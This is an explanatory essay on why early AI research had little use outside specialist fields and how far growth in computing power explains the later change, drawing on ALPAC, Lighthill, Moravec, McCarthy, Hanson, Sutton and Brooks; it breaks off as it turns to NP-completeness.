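# Why early AI research had little effect outside specialist fields, and how much of the later change computing power explains

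## What early AI tried to do, and how little of it was used

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, understanding speech, translating, recognising objects and making plans. A small group of American researchers coined the name in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Over the next half century the field produced many demonstrations but few products that people outside specialist circles used. That changed in roughly the decade after 2012. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture on the history of the name, the historian Thomas Haigh describes twentieth-century AI as "rarely applied outside lab" and the present kind as "widely applied on big tech platforms".

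One explanation for the later change is that computers became fast and cheap enough. Others point to an early lack of knowledge and data, better methods, the cost of maintaining systems, and the time organisations need to adapt. Weighing these explanations requires some defined terms and a record of what researchers promised, what they built and who used it.

### Written rules and learned weights

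From the 1960s to the 1980s, most AI researchers practised symbolic AI. A symbolic program stores symbols that stand for things (a chess piece, a block, a disease) and manipulates them by rules that a person wrote. To solve a problem, it applies its rules to the current state to list the possible next states, does the same for each of those, and searches the growing tree for a state that meets the goal. The tree soon becomes enormous, so programmers add heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which branches to try first.

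A famous example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis at MIT. A user typed English questions and commands about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and the program moved the blocks, answered questions about what it had done and worked out what pronouns referred to. This was possible because the world was small enough for Winograd to write each verb as its own subroutine. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that Winograd later conceded he had carefully scripted the program's published dialogue and that SHRDLU never worked reliably, even within its simulated world. Students read extracts from the dialogue for decades.

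The rival approach lets a machine find its own rules from examples. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, with money from the US Navy, built the Mark I Perceptron to recognise images. According to Haigh's *Between the Booms*, a later Communications of the ACM column, a crude 400-pixel camera fed signals to eight outputs through a layer of 512 adjustable weights, numbers that set how strongly each signal counts. As the machine worked through its examples, it strengthened or weakened the weights until the outputs fitted the examples. This was an early neural network, a model made of simple units whose connection strengths come from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, and Seymour Papert showed that a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. By the 1980s neural networks had vanished from the AI textbooks, though work on them continued, mostly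 under other names.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run a system. Researchers now count it in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Older writers more often give the machine's speed, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), than the total calculation a job required.

Training is the calculation that sets a model's adjustable numbers, or weights, from examples. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. A digital computer doing the Perceptron's work would need roughly 1,000 FLOP for inference on one picture, about one multiplication and one addition for each of the 512 weights. Training repeats this pass for every example, compares each output with the right answer and changes the weights, so it takes many times more calculation. A symbolic program has no training in this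 sense. People write its rules, and nearly all the calculation happens when the program runs.

### A forecast and two verdicts

Herbert Simon of Carnegie Tech, who had written one of the first theorem-proving programs with Allen Newell, made a forecast in 1960 that critics have quoted against the field ever since. In an essay for a volume on the future of the corporation, he predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He thought it would be surprising if duplicating the brain's problem-solving powers took more than a decade.

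The economist Richard Langlois, in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), found a more careful argument in Simon's essay than the famous sentence suggests. Simon forecast what machines would be able to do, and he said explicitly that this did not settle how people would use them. To predict that, he reasoned from comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are faster at both jobs. So Simon did not expect offices without workers in 1985. He was still badly wrong about what machines would be able to do, though he maintained in a 1994 interview that all his predictions except one about chess had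 come true.

Machine translation was the first AI-style research to be officially assessed for what it had delivered. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, which had funded about a decade of work on translating foreign, mainly Russian, text. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related subjects, more than its entire translation bill for a year. It concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, "and none is in immediate prospect".

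Machine translation, strictly defined, meant producing useful translations without human editing. The systems failed by that standard. In 1962, after eight years' work, a Georgetown University project tried to produce useful output and had to bring in human editors, which made the process slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. The US Air Force system turned a phrase about cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". The American Institutes for Research tested readers on physics documents and found that those given raw machine output were 21 percent slower and 10 percent less accurate than those given human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing the machine output narrowed the comprehension gap to 13 percent.

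The ALPAC report printed samples of machine translation from 1964 beside sentences from a famous demonstration that Georgetown and IBM had staged in 1954. The older translations read better, but the 1954 researchers had chosen simple sentences on a narrow range of subjects, while the later systems had to translate an ordinary article on space biology.

The committee objected to the poor quality of machine translation, and it also found hardly any demand that human translators could not meet. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no current requests for a full-time translator. The Air Force paid $36 for a thousand Russian words of edited machine translation, while a government service that used freelance specialists charged $16 for a thousand words of English and did better work. More than 70 percent of the Air Force's cost,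 excluding overheads and equipment, went on correcting the machine's output and recomposing the pages. Two centres in Europe used computers to help human translators instead. At the German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in order, and translators without it needed on average 66 percent more time.

Victor Yngve, who led work on translation at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would come one day but that "considerable basic knowledge" was missing. He thought computers were improving so fast that translation would be economical once it was possible. So in 1966 a leading researcher in the field more or less assumed that computing would get cheaper, and saw missing knowledge as the obstacle.

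Pierce, the committee's chairman, asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year to continue basic research on computers and language, after others had worried that readers would take the report as a reason to stop everything. American funding for translation mostly ended anyway. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a small number of US institutions that still had projects. The damage reached beyond translation because, as Hutchins (1996) points out, most of the funded research on language processing had gone into full-scale translation systems.

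In Britain, the Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to review the whole field of AI as an outsider. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) contains his survey and replies by others. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He objected to work meant to join the two into a single science, chiefly robots and programs that solved puzzles in toy worlds. He wrote that in no part of the field had discoveries produced "the major impact that was then promised".

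Lighthill blamed above all the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. If every step offers ten choices, a plan of n steps has 10ⁿ versions, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion rapidly cancelled the advantage of more powerful computers. He argued that programs succeeded when their designers built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, as with DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He also compared AI with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system built on classical control methods had a certified failure rate below one in ten million, and no AI program had a comparable result.

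John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who helped to coin the term AI, replied to Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He called the comparison with aircraft unfair because radio signals guide an aeroplane to a clear, straight runway, whereas AI methods would be useful for landing on an unmarked dirt strip with cows on it. He also thought Lighthill had overlooked the field's own subject, the structure of problems and of the information needed to solve them. But the two men largely agreed about AI's practical results. McCarthy judged its contribution to applications "significant but so far mostly peripheral" to its central ideas. He cited the programming language LISP, which AI researchers had developed for their own use, and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. He acknowledged that research had been "only moderately successful" and complained of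 colleagues who programmed a computer to do something new, announced that it had done it, and never explained how.

Lighthill's motives are open to question because, according to Haigh, the Council commissioned his survey specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. But McCarthy, a well-placed opponent, conceded much of Lighthill's practical point, so the verdict on applications is hard to dismiss as a biased attack.

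### Did research stall in the 1970s?

In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, his December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh disputes the many accounts that date a first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, from about 1974 to 1980 and hold Lighthill responsible. If they were right, the shortage of products could be explained simply by the research having stopped. Instead of relying on recollections of famous laboratories, Haigh counted people, using the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists.

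SIGART, the ACM's AI group, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, when one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. The international AI conference of 1977 drew nearly 1,000 registrants, compared with ten pioneers at the Dartmouth workshop. References to "artificial intelligence" in Google's corpus of English books also rose steadily through the decade.

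These figures measure interest in AI rather than funding. Joining SIGART required no grant or working program, and the group's own bulletin described much of its constituency as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. In 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency ARPA, soon renamed DARPA, from funding work without a direct military purpose. The agency had been the main patron of AI at MIT and Stanford, and Haigh's Communications of the ACM column allows for real hardship there. People from those few laboratories wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, which may be why their bad years came to be seen as bad years for the whole field. Britain also lost confidence in AI after the Lighthill report, and its next major programme of AI funding came out of a review in 1982. Still, a broad halt in research is hard to reconcile with a community that nearly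 tripled in five years, so the lack of AI products in the 1970s needs some other explanation.

### The boom of the 1980s and the winter that followed

The first serious attempt to sell AI came in the early 1980s, when start-up companies formed to build expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human experts in a narrow field, such as the diagnosis of blood infections. They were encouraged by a few showpieces such as XCON, which configured computer orders at the manufacturer DEC. Governments also backed AI. Japan announced its Fifth Generation computing project, and Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading advocate of expert systems, campaigned for an American response. Britain started the Alvey programme, and in 1983 DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA told Congress that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use as soon as the hardware improved.

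At the 1984 meeting of the American AI association, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which autonomous vehicles would fail to roll, the Japanese project would go nowhere, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people, he said, were already calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. He thought it unlikely. According to Haigh's Communications of the ACM column on the boom, events had closely matched this worst case by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert-system software collapsed because few customers could maintain the systems.

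Haigh dates the real winter from this point because the signs of decline are consistent, unlike those for the 1970s. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached bottom around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Investors stopped backing start-ups. No AI researcher won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010. By 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. The slump may have been partly Anglo-American, since AI publications and funding in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s. The count of mentions is also an imperfect measure, because it would fall just as far if the work carried on under other names, and McDermott had already joked about projects being renamed.

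### Successes that lost the name

Some AI work did come into wider use. In the 1980s people used "expert system" for almost any program that automated a complicated process by applying written rules. In the 1990s, Haigh reports in his Communications of the ACM column on the winter years, the software industry sold the same basic idea as "business logic", and rule-based automation also became central to network security. IBM's speech-recognition group never regarded its work as AI, although ARPA had classed its own speech programme that way. Haigh argues that whether work was called AI depended more on the people, institutions and funders involved than on its technical content. By the early 2000s iRobot, founded by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks and his students, had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into homes.

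The largest claim for AI's hidden success concerns DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which US forces used to plan and schedule transport in the Gulf crisis of 1991. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in later editions of their standard AI textbook that DART planned for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and did in hours what had previously taken weeks. They add that, according to DARPA, this one application more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. DARPA had paid for the research and had every reason to defend it, and the textbook gives no figures for the money saved or spent, so readers can't check the claim there. It may be true, since moving an army is expensive and AI research in those decades was cheap by comparison. Even then, it would describe only one very large customer with an unusual problem.

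Because of this relabelling, "few products" is too harsh if one counts every program with an AI ancestor, and part of the decline after 1990 was only a decline in the use of the label. But a rule for approving refunds is a long way from Simon's manager, and a vacuum cleaner that follows the skirting board is a long way from a general-purpose robot. The failures that ALPAC and Lighthill listed don't depend on labels either. In 1966 no machine could turn a Russian scientific article into usable English without an editor, and in 1972 none could read ordinary handwriting. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Rule-following software spread widely, but the abilities that early researchers most wanted to reproduce (language, perception and general problem-solving) hardly left the laboratory before the 1990s.

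### Three questions often run together

People who ask why early AI "failed" are usually asking several questions at once, and more computing power would matter differently to each.

Some early AI programs did their task badly no matter how much anyone was prepared to spend. Yngve thought translation programs lacked the necessary knowledge, and Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would cancel any gains from better hardware. If either was right, a faster computer in 1970 would have produced the same disappointing results sooner. Whether it would have can only be settled by looking at each method separately.

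Some results that worked still went unused, for reasons that could lie entirely outside the program. Even if the Air Force's machine had translated Russian perfectly in 1964, it would have entered an American market worth about $22 million a year, with a surplus of good translators working at low rates. An expert system could give sound advice and still cost more to keep up to date than its owner could afford. Simon's bookkeepers and stenographers are another example, because a machine may be able to do a job without being economical to use for it.

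The later spread of AI may have had causes other than the removal of the earlier obstacles. When Apple put the Siri voice assistant on the iPhone in 2011, the speech recognition ran on powerful computers in distant data centres and reached people through their phones. Cheap computing helped make that possible, as did mobile networks, the phone itself and a company with millions of customers.

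## The argument that the computers were too slow

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's who worked on computer vision at Stanford, attributed AI's meagre results to slow computers. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec 1976) argued that intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to build, that computers were about a million times less powerful than the brain, that this shortage of computing power was distorting research, and that falling prices would soon end it. Moravec went on revising the argument for almost thirty years.

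### The estimate of 1976

Moravec thought engineers could probably build intelligent machines because evolution had produced clever animals on separate branches. Octopuses and vertebrates last shared an ancestor that resembled a hydra, yet a Cousteau film showed an octopus pulling the cork from a bowl to reach a lobster. He argued that animals that came close to human intelligence all had nervous systems of about a hundred billion neurons, so engineers would need comparable processing power.

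He estimated how much computation human vision does in a second. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated what the eye sends to the brain as a picture of a million pixels. Near the retina, a thin layer of neurons applies one simple operation to the whole picture, such as picking out edges. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as that layer, which suggested a thousand operations for each picture. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, so the total came to 10,000 operations a second, each on a million pixels.

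Moravec used a PDP-10, the standard machine in the AI laboratories of the 1970s. Applying one visual operation to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels took it at least 10 seconds, even with code carefully written by hand. A million-pixel picture is 16 times as big and would take 160 seconds. The PDP-10 would therefore need 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million seconds, or more than eighteen days, to do the 10,000 operations that the visual system does in one second. Moravec lowered his estimate of the gap from 1.6 million times to 100,000 times because he thought a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

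Moravec also compared the PDP-10 with the brain by the number of different states each could move into. In a microsecond the PDP-10 could carry out one of 2⁵ instructions on one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations. Each choice carries 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits, which gives 27 million bits a second. The order of many instructions doesn't affect the result, so he subtracted up to 18.5 million bits for the possible reorderings of a million instructions, leaving as few as 8.5 million. For the brain he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, or 40 trillion bits a second. The ratio is between 1.5 million and 5 million, which he rounded to a million. The agreement between his two methods is weaker support than it looks, because the second treats a neuron as a plain switch, and Moravec admitted that his assumptions were "not unassailable".

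Researchers rarely had even a whole PDP-10 to themselves. Moravec estimated that sharing the machine with other users cut the available computing power by a factor of ten, and that writing in a convenient language instead of machine code cut it by another factor of ten to a hundred.

He thought this shortage of computing power had sent the field in the wrong direction. In his view, researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, but their computers were too slow to run them, so they spent their careers looking for shortcuts that might not exist. He compared this with designing an underpowered aeroplane, which is very hard, whereas "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can then learn aerodynamics from the clumsy machines that leave the ground. He thought more computing power would likewise let AI researchers run rival methods and keep whichever worked.

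The price of an electronic component had been falling tenfold every five years. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five, as microprocessors went into washing machines and cars, and tenfold in the five after that. He therefore expected a million dollars to buy the power of a human brain by about 1986, which did not happen. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004) lists his successive forecasts: an Apollo-scale effort lasting ten years, then a supercomputer in about twenty years, then a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. Over the same period he raised his estimate of the power required from one trillion operations a second to ten trillion and then a hundred trillion. These revisions damage his record as a forecaster, but they do not support the view that the computers of 1976 were fast enough, since each increase put those computers further below the power he thought necessary.

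### McCarthy's test

McCarthy replied to his student within three weeks. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the computing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for. He also thought that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough. He therefore saw a lack of ideas as the obstacle. He granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase, but he called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

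McCarthy also proposed a way to check that claim. Anyone who knew how to make a machine see by brute force could prove it on a slow computer by processing a single picture. Moravec's thousand operations, at 160 seconds each, would take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that the newer KL-10 would need only 32,000 seconds, about nine hours.

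A long run on a slow computer is a fair test of a program that a person writes, because the knowledge is already in the rules and one run shows whether they work. In 1996, for example, a theorem prover called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and settled a conjecture that had been open for sixty years. A computer as fast as the PDP-10 would have needed about five years, which is slow but possible. But nobody writes such a program correctly at the first attempt, and a researcher who wanted to try each change on a hundred pictures would have waited about six months for each result.

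The test doesn't work for a program that must learn, because before training there is no correct program to run, only a network with arbitrary weights. Suppose that a learned vision program also needs 160,000 seconds for one picture, and that it must learn from a million pictures. Processing each picture once would take a PDP-10 about 5,000 years and a KL-10 about 1,000. Those figures leave out the time needed to adjust the weights, and training usually goes through the examples many times. One such picture, at eight bits a pixel, would have taken up most of the PDP-10's memory of 9.4 million bits.

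McCarthy was probably right that nobody in 1976 knew a method that would let a computer see if it ran for long enough. But if the missing idea was learning from examples on a very large scale, it was missing partly because computers were too slow to run the experiment that would have shown it working. Researchers also didn't have a million labelled pictures, and a faster computer would not have supplied them.

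### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec (1998) based a later version of the argument on history, claiming in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI did not improve to match. Moravec explained this by saying that the computers AI programs ran on had hardly become faster at all.

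In the late 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). In the 1960s they bought medium-sized machines for a few million dollars and got much the same speed. The PDP-10 of the 1970s ran at just under 1 MIPS. The VAX of the early 1980s, at $100,000, the Sun-3 workstation of the mid-1980s, at $10,000, and the cheapest personal computer of 1990, at $1,000, all ran at about the same speed. A fixed sum bought far more computation than before, but the field used the gain to put more machines in the hands of more people. In *The big freeze* (1998), the caption to a chart of these machines, Moravec calls this a dilution and adds that funding was also falling.

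The growth of SIGART in the 1970s fits this account, since many more people were sharing budgets that had not grown to match. According to *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), the largest scientific computers ran about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10 but cost around $10 million, compared with half a million dollars for a new PDP-10. These faster machines went mostly to physicists, chemists and weapons laboratories.

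After 1990 there was no reason to buy a computer for less than $1,000, and the computing power available to each AI program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec drew on three decades of work on robot vision to make a scale of what computers could do at each speed.

| Speed | What a vision program could do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
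| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as in smart bombs, cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road, as the Navlab vehicles did on long trips |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the surroundings coarsely in three dimensions |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row comes from programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS, which is McCarthy's kind of demonstration. The scale cannot separate the effect of speed from the effect of better methods, because programmers also became more skilled over those thirty years. Moravec noticed that the best method changed with the speed. At 1 MIPS the best programs were small and carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS a program could weigh so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that learning set the numbers better than people could. Programs that read printed text changed in the same way.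 At 10 MIPS they used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and at 100 MIPS they learned unusual typefaces from examples. Speech recognition changed similarly.

### The power of a brain for a thousand dollars

In the 1998 paper, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power again, this time from the retina alone. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A robot vision program uses about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 million MIPS. He predicted that home computers costing about $1,000 would reach that figure before 2030.

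In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, a flat and highly optimised piece of tissue, was representative of the rest of the brain. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume would give 1 million to 10 million MIPS, while Sandberg's own count of signals passing between columns of the cortex gave 10 billion. Moravec defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can as easily make one large neuron as two small ones. Even so, the reasonable estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand.

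Taken at face value, Moravec's forecast has held up well. His figure of 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions a second. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, has a rated peak of about 105 trillion FLOP a second. It went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, twice the price he forecast but five years before his deadline.

But MIPS and FLOP do not convert exactly. Some instructions fetch a number from memory or jump to another part of the program instead of doing arithmetic, so Moravec's 100 instructions per detection need fewer than 100 FLOP, and the comparison understates what the card can do. However, a graphics processor reaches its rated peak only when thousands of small units do the same thing at once and the data arrive in time, and many programs fall well short of it. Sandberg pointed out that a MIPS rating also depends heavily on the test program. Moravec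 replied that he took his figures from several standard test suites, which usually agreed to within a factor of two. The comparison follows his own practice, since in 2004 he counted a supercomputer's FLOP as operations, but it is accurate only to within a factor of ten or so.

Memory is a bigger problem for the forecast. Moravec thought a balanced machine needs about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. The card has 32,000 megabytes, about 3,000 times too few. His figure also covers only running a finished mind. He expected manufacturers to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them and then copy the result into every robot, so his thousand-dollar machine would have depended on a much more expensive one.

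### Hanson's objections

In the same commentary, Robin Hanson, then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley with an interest in AI, asked whose computer set the pace of AI progress. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, funders could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and dismissing the rest. If it was the fastest machine that anyone in the field could use, Moravec had to show what that machine was. Hanson believed that some AI researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

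Several laboratories received a parallel computer with 4,096 processors. In 1992, on a sabbatical at its manufacturer, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on it. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 million instructions per second from the machine, compared with 20 million from his desktop computer. He wrote that other users had the same experience and that the machines in AI laboratories stood mostly idle. Special computers for robot vision generally took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers could do the work more cheaply. The field had also never had the money for a real supercomputer, and McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that they did not need one.

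Moravec calculated that confiscating the equipment of 99 percent of AI sites and handing it to the remaining 1 percent would multiply their computing power by a hundred, equal to about seven years of hardware progress. But he thought the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that the remaining sites would still have ten times as much each, so by Moravec's logic the plan should go ahead.

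Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, each computer reaches the target in year 20. If the funder dismisses half the researchers and spends the savings on hardware, the computers reach it in year 19. With 125 researchers they reach it in year 17, and with ten in year 14. Moravec did not believe the ten-person result, because ten people could not make enough attempts and discovery depends partly on luck. Hanson pointed out that the model left out how many attempts the job required and how that number varied with the size of the staff. If crowding did not make researchers less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap.

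That plan looks foolish because research takes years of trial and error, which more money cannot shorten to a day. But if Moravec accepts this, he must also accept that the number of people and the time they have had limit AI, and that compute is one of several inputs that are more useful in combination. He did concede this for extreme cases, writing that with a sudden large increase in hardware "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He claimed only that compute set the pace under the conditions of the 1990s.

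Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of evidence. The areas that had kept pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these because they seemed to need fast machines, and had instead chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew. If those problems did depend on knowledge, there was no reason to expect faster machines to solve them. Moravec answered that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought, when most human skill is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the gathering of that knowledge would also keep pace with computer speed, and Moravec never quite answered him. In the same commentary, the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch gave an example that was awkward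 for Moravec's argument. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, and little came of it.

### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that use more computation have won by a large margin in the long run, because the cost of computation falls exponentially. Over the few years of a research project, the available compute looks fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the subject. This works and pleases the researcher, but it also makes the program complicated and hard to scale. When the cost falls again, a method that can use the extra computation overtakes the program. Sutton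 named two kinds of method that seem able to use any amount of compute: search, which examines more possibilities, and learning, which fits more adjustable numbers to more examples.

Moravec claimed that little works below a certain threshold of computing power. Sutton's claim is about which of two methods will win as power grows, and he did not say that the programs of the 1970s would have succeeded on faster machines. He also wrote that compute paid off in speech recognition once researchers had found a way to use it, which is compatible with McCarthy's view that ideas were missing. Sutton's cases were chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision, so Hanson's complaint about Moravec's list applies to most of them as well.

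Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He thought Sutton had overlooked where the human effort went. The best image-labelling programs of the time were convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture. People designed them that way because an object can appear anywhere, and a network that had to learn this from data would need many times more computation to train. People also choose the network's design, the training procedure and the examples, and they write the labels. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to move human work from the program into the data and then say that the program had worked without it.

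Brooks also had practical complaints. Training had become so expensive that only very large companies could afford it. Some computer architects were reporting that the time for a single chip to double its computation had grown from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks concluded that a method should be judged by everything it requires, including human ingenuity.

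Sutton and Brooks disagreed less about network design than it seems, since Sutton wrote in his essay that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances. Brooks was too pessimistic about chips. Nvidia's fastest card for home computers in 2018 was rated at about 13 trillion FLOP a second, and the 2025 card is about eight times faster. He was right about electricity, though, as the newer card draws more than twice the power. His objection about labels is the most useful one for explaining the later success of AI. If a faster computer is useful only with a million pictures that people have labelled, computing power cannot explain all of that success.

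Large language models, neural networks trained to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text, raise the same difficulty. Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build bigger ones, but Sutton doubts that they are a clear example. In an interview of September 2025, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He said that search and learning, which researchers once dismissed as "weak methods", had "totally won" the old contest. But he called the bitter lesson an observation about one seventy-year period, which need not hold for the next seventy years.

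The language researcher Anna Rogers doubts that such a system could replace language models. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), she argues that Sutton's analogy with games fits language badly. A program can produce as many new game positions as it likes by playing, but facts and turns of phrase have to keep coming from people. Text that a model generates for itself can teach it the form of a summary but not what the summary should contain. If she is right, the terabytes that Hanson asked about were always a separate requirement, because computing power could use that text but not create it.

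Brooks still holds this view. In a September 2025 essay on humanoid robots, he argued that the great successes of machine learning in speech, images and text all relied on methods people had engineered for preparing the data, and that nobody has an equivalent for touch.

Sutton has put more and more weight on missing ideas. In a 2025 interview, published in Japanese as IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, he said that more computing power is useful but not the core of intelligence. In May 2026 he gave a lecture at MIT on OaK, his design for a program that sets its own problems and learns throughout its life. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he admitted that he could show no large-scale examples, because OaK needs networks that keep learning without losing what they already know, and after forty years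 researchers still have no reliable way to build them. He said "we just have to see" whether something else will replace language models.

Two months later, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sutton had left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". His long-term goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable numbers that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, the figure Brooks had cited against him in 2019.

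## Search programs: how much faster machines helped

Sutton named search as one of two methods that can use any amount of compute. Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would cancel out any extra compute a search program got. Each was partly right, because the benefit of a faster machine depends on how many choices a problem offers at each step.

A search program works through a tree of possible moves and, in a game, the opponent's replies. With b choices at each step, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps. Ten choices and 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would need 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 million years. A computer a million times faster would need about 3 years. But if the problem grows from 20 steps to 26, the faster computer would also need about 3 million years.

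If each position offers b legal moves, a computer that can check N sequences of moves in the time allowed can look log N / log b moves ahead. A computer ten times faster can look log 10 / log b moves further. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so the gain is about 0.65 of a move, counting each player's move separately.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program search further ahead in the same time by skipping replies that cannot change its final choice. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now examining a second one. If the first reply it checks wins the opponent a piece for nothing, it can reject the second move without checking the other 34 replies, because the opponent would choose that reply or a stronger one. If the program tries good moves first, pruning cuts the effective number of choices to about the square root of 35, or roughly 6, and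 a tenfold speed-up then adds about 1.3 steps.

At a depth of 12 steps, a full search covers 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions and a well-pruned one about 2 billion. Pruning therefore cuts the work more than a billion-fold, far more than the 100,000-fold gain in computer power that Moravec counted between 1960 and 1990. But programmers can get the gain from pruning only once, while computers kept getting faster.

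### What NP-completeness added

After pruning was developed, researchers could still hope that somebody would find an equally good method for every search problem, or one that eliminated the combinatorial explosion. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently gave them reason to doubt this.

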